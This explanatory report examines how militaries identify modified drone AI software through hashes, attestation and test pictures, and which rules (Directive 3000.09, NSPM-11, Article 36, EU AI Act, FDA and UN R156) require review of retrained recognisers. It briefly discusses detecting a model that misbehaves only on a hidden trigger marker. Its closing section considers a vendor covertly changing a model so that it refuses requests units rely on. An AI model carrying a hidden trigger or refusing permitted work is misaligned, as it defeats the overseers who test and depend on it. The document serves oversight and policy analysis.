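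An inspector can avoid the problem by using ordinary pictures from recent flights. In the example, the inspector would need 59 ordinary pictures instead of six special ones to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one changed answer. The larger number hardly matters for a detector that processes 25 pictures a second. But ordinary pictures won't reveal a model that misbehaves only when it sees a particular marker, so they are better for finding careless modifications than deliberate sabotage.

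### Isolated, repaired and captured drones

An inspector with a laptop can run attestation without a network, but a laptop with an old list of hashes would report a newly approved version as unknown. According to the 2026 survey of small-drone security, managing keys and checking computers could also be difficult at scale. *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (2025) describes protocols that let the drones in a swarm attest together. This could save time, but only for drones in contact with one another.

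Repairs cause a different problem, because the private key identifies a circuit board, not a whole drone. If a workshop moves the board from drone 212 into drone 417, the report will be genuine but carry the wrong number. If the workshop fits a new board, the laptop will not recognise the new key. Ukrainian workshops replace components constantly, so they would need a quick way to register a board with its new airframe. A replacement camera or radio may also have its own firmware, which the main processor may never measure.

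An enemy who captures a drone and extracts its private key can sign false reports in that drone's name. The office therefore has to cancel the keys of lost drones, and each drone should have its own key so that one loss does not affect the rest. Units that treat drones as consumables may not report which ones they have lost, so the office would not know which keys to cancel.

### Proving a claim to a rival

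Two rival states might agree that their drones will not attack without a human operator's approval. Neither would let the other read its software, and a hash would be useless to a rival that had never examined the hashed file.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting an AI chip and a second processor in a sealed enclosure. The second processor could see everything that enters and leaves the chip. It could sign a statement that the software meets an agreed condition, without revealing the software. Tampering with the enclosure would erase the secrets stored inside, including the key for signing statements. The design would be open source, so both sides could inspect it.

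Petrie and colleagues wrote mainly about chips in data centres. They call the use in military drones more speculative, and say it would be very difficult to ensure that nobody can swap out the chip during a conflict. This doubt is serious, because front-line workshops routinely replace drones' circuit boards. A state could show its rival sealed chips in peacetime and fit standard ones when a war began. The scheme could still give rivals some confidence before a war, when they might be deciding whether to deploy such drones.

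In another of their options, the second processor could block the chip unless it received a firmware update at regular intervals, for example every three months. Whoever controlled the rules could change the interval, but this option would suit drones badly because a drone that spent too long in storage or out of contact would stop working.

### Copying, comparing and rolling back

AI software is much easier to track than armour or airframes, because people can copy it exactly. Staff at Anniston Army Depot had to inspect trucks by eye, but an office that collects hashes from 1,000 drones can sort them into groups with identical software almost immediately. It might find 700 with the approved version, 250 with one brigade's adapter, and 50 with a threshold nobody had reported.

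Testers could then examine three versions instead of 1,000 drones. They could copy the brigade's adapter and run it on stored pictures in a laboratory while the drones kept flying. Engineers can't do this with a repaired helicopter, because another helicopter with the same repair would still be a different machine.

Changes to a model's weights are also easier to undo than physical ones. Removing welded armour takes hours and doesn't repair a suspension worn out by the extra load, but a crew can restore an old weights file in minutes and get exactly the same numbers. As with Knight Capital's servers, though, the old file may not suit the rest of the system, for instance if the crew has also fitted a new camera.

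## Which changes need a new review, and who decides?

An inspector who has identified the version on a drone still needs to know whether it needed a new review. US policy requires tests after a change to an autonomous weapon, but senior officials have to approve the weapon again only if the new version differs substantially from the one they approved. Some civil regulators are more precise. A medical device maker, for example, can agree with the regulator in advance on which changes it may make and which tests each must pass.

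### Testing under Directive 3000.09

The main American rules are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected.

The directive doesn't cover unarmed platforms, so a drone that only shows vehicles to an operator is exempt, even if artillery then fires at those vehicles. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues for treating the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. If the Pentagon agreed, changes to that software would need review wherever it ran.

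For armed drones, the testing rule covers "any further changes to the system" after initial operational testing. Testers must confirm that critical safety features have not become worse and identify any new operating states. Under the directive, each new or revised operating state "will undergo appropriate and tailored additional T&E" (test and evaluation).

An *operating state* is a variable or set of variables that reflects the system's status. A drone might have separate states for searching, tracking and attacking. Retraining its recogniser would not add a state, but it would change what the drone does while searching. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives machine learning as an example of something that can change an operating state and so require new tests.

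On either reading, the words "any further changes" cover retraining. The rule is less clear about how much testing it requires. A tester could check that the drone still obeys an order to abort, and call that an appropriate test of its safety features, without checking how often it mistakes a shed for a vehicle. The Pentagon's test office can direct further tests of new system states, but it has lost most of its staff. The military services must test changes whether or not the office oversees the weapon.

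The directive also requires testers to show that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

### When senior officials must approve a weapon again

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, though semi-autonomous weapons and some defensive systems do not. A modified version of an approved weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those of the approved version, enough that the existing approval no longer covers it.

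Whether a change needs a new review depends heavily on the wording of the original approval. If reviewers approved an autonomous drone for farmland in summer, a version retrained for snow would probably need a new review. If they approved it for ground operations in Europe, the same retrained version might not. A broad approval avoids repeated reviews, but it is justified only if the original trials covered the whole range of approved conditions. The service that owns the weapon decides whether to submit it for a new review, and can ask a working group for advice.

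Commanders of US operations need senior approval to modify an exempt weapon so that it operates outside its exemption, for instance by letting a semi-autonomous drone choose its own targets. Such a change can be very small. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of Anduril's Altius drones. Their technical abilities might qualify them as autonomous, but their operators reportedly make the final decision to attack. If a force dropped that procedure, a semi-autonomous weapon could become an autonomous one even though the hash of every file on the drone stayed the same.

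The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in "cases of urgent military need". As worded, the waiver does not apply to the separate testing rules. It also needs no end date, unlike an aircraft's interim flight clearance. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon must now notify Congress of any waiver.

How closely programmes follow such rules is uncertain. Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, described an October GAO report in which officials told auditors that Pentagon weapons and projects using AI did not always adhere closely to the department's AI guidelines. The projects included target recognition and counter-camouflage, which are the same kind of work the drone's recogniser does. The finding is about AI guidelines in general, so it doesn't show how often programmes skip tests after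 a change.

### The update ordered in June 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Secretary of War 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09. Just Security described the update as pending in late July. It is unconfirmed whether Hegseth has issued it since, so the 2023 text is the latest version whose rules on modifications are known. The Pentagon must notify the defence committees of any change within 30 days and explain the reasons, so Congress should learn of an update even if the public does not.

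NSPM-11 gives few details of what the update will require for modified weapons. The new text must respect the chain of command, and the department must review it every year, but the memorandum does not set a threshold for when a modified weapon must be tested or approved again. Its most specific rule on changes is that no company or adversary may be able to "materially modify" an AI system that the forces depend on without the federal government's knowledge and approval. The memorandum has no matching rule for a brigade that retrains a model. It also gave officials 120 days to submit standard test methods for national security AI, including methods for systems already in service. These may eventually settle how much retesting a change needs.

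Congress may add its own rules. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate committee backed detailed provisions on autonomous weapons, while the House version left more to the Pentagon. It was uncertain whether the Senate provisions would become law. A law already passed for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to develop a standard way of assessing the AI models it uses, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

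### Legal reviews and British policy

Some changes may also require a legal review. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires states that develop or acquire a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The article does not mention modified weapons, but the International Committee of the Red Cross interprets it as covering them, particularly when the change alters what the weapon does.

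The United States has not joined the protocol, but Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review of the "acquisition, procurement, or modification" of the weapons it covers. The directive is clearer than the treaty about whether modifications need a review, though it doesn't state how large a modification must be to need one. Under Article 36, each state reviews its own weapons and need not publish the result, so outsiders seldom learn whether a modified weapon had a review.

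For a recogniser, the main legal issue is whether the weapon can distinguish military targets from civilian objects. If retraining makes the recogniser misclassify more tractors as armoured vehicles, the change matters much more when the drone attacks by itself than when an operator checks each classification.

The United Kingdom is a party to the protocol and also has its own policy on military AI, Joint Service Publication 936. According to The Cove, an Australian Army site for professional education, version 1.1 is dated 13 November 2024 and its standard is "appropriate human oversight". That standard describes a result the system must achieve, but not how large a change must be to require a new review. A retrained recogniser could fail the standard if it produced more false reports than operators had time to check.

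### When retraining looks like an ordinary update

A rule on which changes need a new review won't help if staff treat retraining as routine maintenance. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) examines this risk in the Software Acquisition Pathway, the Pentagon's main process for buying software.

They invented two programmes and followed each through the planning documents that the pathway requires. Targeting AI combined images, radar and signals intelligence to recommend targets to a human operator, and had to work with poor communications. The other was conventional software for planning fuel-efficient flights. If the guidance worked for the flight planner but not for Targeting AI, the gap was probably specific to AI.

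Lugo and Davis rated the guidance on five concerns. "Explicit" meant that it gave a direct instruction, such as a named role or a trigger for a decision. "Partial" meant that it was relevant but too vague for different offices to apply consistently, and "Absent" meant that it offered nothing useful. These were the ratings for Targeting AI:

| Concern | Rating | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Data governance and rights | Partial | No minimum standard for recording where training data came from or how well people labelled it |
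| Testing and assurance | Explicit | The AI-specific guidance is separate from the core testing rules, so an office may overlook it |
| Cybersecurity and traceability | Partial | No required record linking the data, weights and software to the deployed settings |
| Lifecycle management | Partial | No clear triggers for retraining or renewed authorisation |
| Human oversight | Partial | No dedicated planning document or review point |

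The lifecycle gap creates what Lugo and Davis call "procedural flattening", in which a team may handle a material change to a model as an ordinary software update and skip the performance checks the model needs. The same guidance was generally adequate for the flight planner, whose logic changes only when programmers edit it. Lugo and Davis recommend that each AI programme write down in advance what should trigger retraining, a return to the old version or a new authorisation.

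This prediction is based on documents rather than observation of real programmes. One of the two researchers made all the main ratings, so there is no measure of whether another expert would agree. Some ratings may also be wrong for weapons. The researchers listed their documents in November 2025, before the Pentagon's new requirement for software bills of materials, so traceability may have improved since. Their list of principal documents omits Directive 3000.09, whose testing rule would apply if Targeting AI were part of a weapon. But their lifecycle rating may be too generous, because it draws on a White House budget office memorandum that exempts national security systems, which include weapons.

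### Civil rules for later changes

The European Union's AI Act requires a new assessment of a high-risk AI system after a *substantial modification*. This is a change made after an AI system goes on the market or into service that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment, and that either affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's intended purpose. Anyone who makes such a change to a high-risk system, including a customer, takes on the legal duties of a provider.

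Under the Act, if a system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider described and assessed at the start do not count as substantial, which gives providers a reason to plan changes in advance. The Act excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether or not it has been modified. A brigade would therefore have no duties under it, although a company selling the same recogniser for civilian work might.

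The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has developed advance approval in more detail. Its *predetermined change control plans* let the maker of a medical device obtain approval for later changes together with the device. In guidance completed in December 2024, the FDA set out three parts of a plan:

- a description of the specific changes the maker intends to make
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each change, with the results it must achieve
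- an assessment of the benefits and risks, including how the changes might affect one another.

The plan should also state whether every device will receive the same change or versions will differ between sites, such as hospitals. If a new version fails its tests, the maker can't release it under the plan. A change outside the plan is subject to the ordinary rules, which may require a new submission to the FDA.

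UN Regulation No. 156, which the European Union and Japan apply to cars, focuses on the manufacturer's update process. Before sending out an update, the manufacturer must determine whether it affects anything the authority approved. If it does, the manufacturer must obtain an extension or a new approval. The manufacturer must also identify which vehicles should receive the update and check that it is compatible with their current configuration. If installation fails, the vehicle must be able to return to the previous version or enter a safe state.

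Under the regulation, each set of approved functions has a software identification number, which changes when an update requires a new or extended approval. An inspector can normally read the number through the car's diagnostic port. Of the civil rules, this one deals most directly with fleets in which some vehicles have missed an update. But it assumes that the manufacturer makes the changes, which is often untrue of drones at the front.

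### Retraining the recogniser for winter

Suppose a brigade retrains its drones' recogniser on winter pictures. In snow, the new version finds 850 of 1,000 vehicles, up from 600. In daylight without snow, it mistakes 40 of 1,000 sheds for vehicles, up from 10. The drones still do the same job. The rules would lead to different reviews, if each applied to the drone:

| Rule | Result for the winter version | Who decides |
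|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09, testing | Needs tests, but the amount is unclear | The military service, with direction from the test office |
| Directive 3000.09, senior approval | Not needed if an operator selects the targets; otherwise depends on the wording of the original approval | The service first, then three senior officials |
| Article 36 | A new legal review is more likely if the drone attacks by itself | The state's own legal advisers |
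| JSP 936 | Acceptable if operators can still check the extra false reports | The UK Ministry of Defence |
| EU AI Act | Probably a substantial modification, unless the developer planned for it | The brigade, which would become the provider |
| FDA change plan | Fails if the plan limits false reports | The maker, within limits the FDA has approved |
| UN Regulation 156 | Needs an extended approval and a new software number if it affects an approved characteristic | The maker first, then the approval authority |

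A change plan gives the brigade the clearest instructions. It might require the new version to find at least 800 of 1,000 vehicles in snow, and require 95% confidence that it mistakes fewer than 2% of daylight sheds for vehicles. The winter version meets the snow requirement but not the shed requirement.

The brigade then retrains the model again with some of the original pictures mixed in. This version finds 820 vehicles in snow and mistakes 12 sheds for vehicles. With 12 errors in 1,000, the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate is about 1.9%, which is low enough for the brigade to release this version without asking anyone. Under the other rules, the brigade would still have to find out how much testing was appropriate or whether the change was substantial.

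Repeated attempts weaken the test. A model that really mistakes 2% of sheds has roughly a 4% chance of passing with 12 errors or fewer. If a unit tried 20 such versions, one a night for 20 nights, and the results were independent, the chance that at least one would pass is 1 − 0.96^20, or about 56%. A plan for nightly retraining would therefore need fresh test pictures and either a stricter limit or a cap on attempts.

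### Who should approve the change?

Central reapproval of every change would give one office a complete record and the chance to stop a bad version before it spread. The office could also test abilities that a brigade had not thought about, such as finding vehicles when there is no snow. The case for central reapproval is strong when a small change to the weights can have large effects. But it would take a lot of work. If 20 units each produced a version every night and a team needed two days to test one, the office would need 40 teams. Units with an urgent problem would probably not wait, and the office would then know less than if it had allowed some changes without reapproval.

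Delegated approval within preset limits avoids most of that delay. The central authority defines the permitted changes and the required tests once, and a unit can use its modified version as soon as it passes. Electronic warfare units already do something partly similar by keeping threat data separate from the core program. But this approach only covers changes that someone foresaw. A plan written for snow won't cover an enemy who starts hiding vehicles under a new kind of net, and tests chosen in advance can miss new kinds of failure. That is a greater problem for a general language model than for a recogniser with a short list of possible outputs.

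Permitted changes can also add up. Suppose the plan lets each version's detection rate for vehicles in daylight fall one percentage point below the previous version's. After 12 updates, the rate could fall from 95% to 83% without any update breaking the rule. The authority can prevent this by comparing every version with the certified baseline instead of the previous version. Aviation regulators have to consider successive changes together for the same reason.

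Commander's discretion lets the person who knows what the unit loses by waiting make the decision. A brigade that can't find vehicles in snow may lose soldiers while it waits, and officials in a distant office won't feel that pressure. The July 2025 drone memorandum already gives colonels much of this authority. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* observes that NSPM-11 likewise places accountability for AI in the military chain of command, not with an outside regulator.

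A commander can weigh a risk properly only if someone has measured it. Maintenance staff do this for battle damage repairs, but a brigade may have nobody who can do it for a retrained model. Holding the commander responsible after a mistaken attack does not fix this, because he would still have made the decision without test results. Other people also share the risk, including a farmer whose tractor looks like a target and a neighbouring unit that borrows the drone.

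Preset limits are the best-supported option for the winter recogniser, provided that the authority supplies the daylight pictures for the test. Without those pictures, the brigade would in practice be exercising commander's discretion, even if the rule were called a preset limit.

### When the vendor can change the model

The armed forces also worry about changes they did not make. Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one on 25 September 2026.

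The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In August a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

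The government's concern is technically sound. A vendor that runs a model on its own servers can replace it without the user noticing, and tests of commercial services have found many unexplained changes. Even a well-meant update could make a model refuse requests that a unit relies on. A vendor that objects to some military uses might also have a motive to do this deliberately.

But the dispute began over which uses the contract would permit. The risk of later changes depends on how the vendor delivers the model. If the government keeps the weights on an isolated network, the vendor can't alter them until somebody installs a new version. A hash would show whether the file was still the approved one, but not whether the model already tended to refuse certain requests when it was delivered. Testers would have to check for that before the government accepted the model, whichever company made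 it.

NSPM-11's rule against unapproved modifications also bars vendors from disabling AI systems. To the extent the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that many people see the termination rule as a response to the Anthropic case.

Requiring approval for vendors' changes would further delay fixes for serious faults, which can already be slow to arrive. The Patriot correction took ten days to reach Dhahran. The government and the vendor could agree on a change plan for urgent fixes, under which the government tests each fix on its own copy of the system before installing it.
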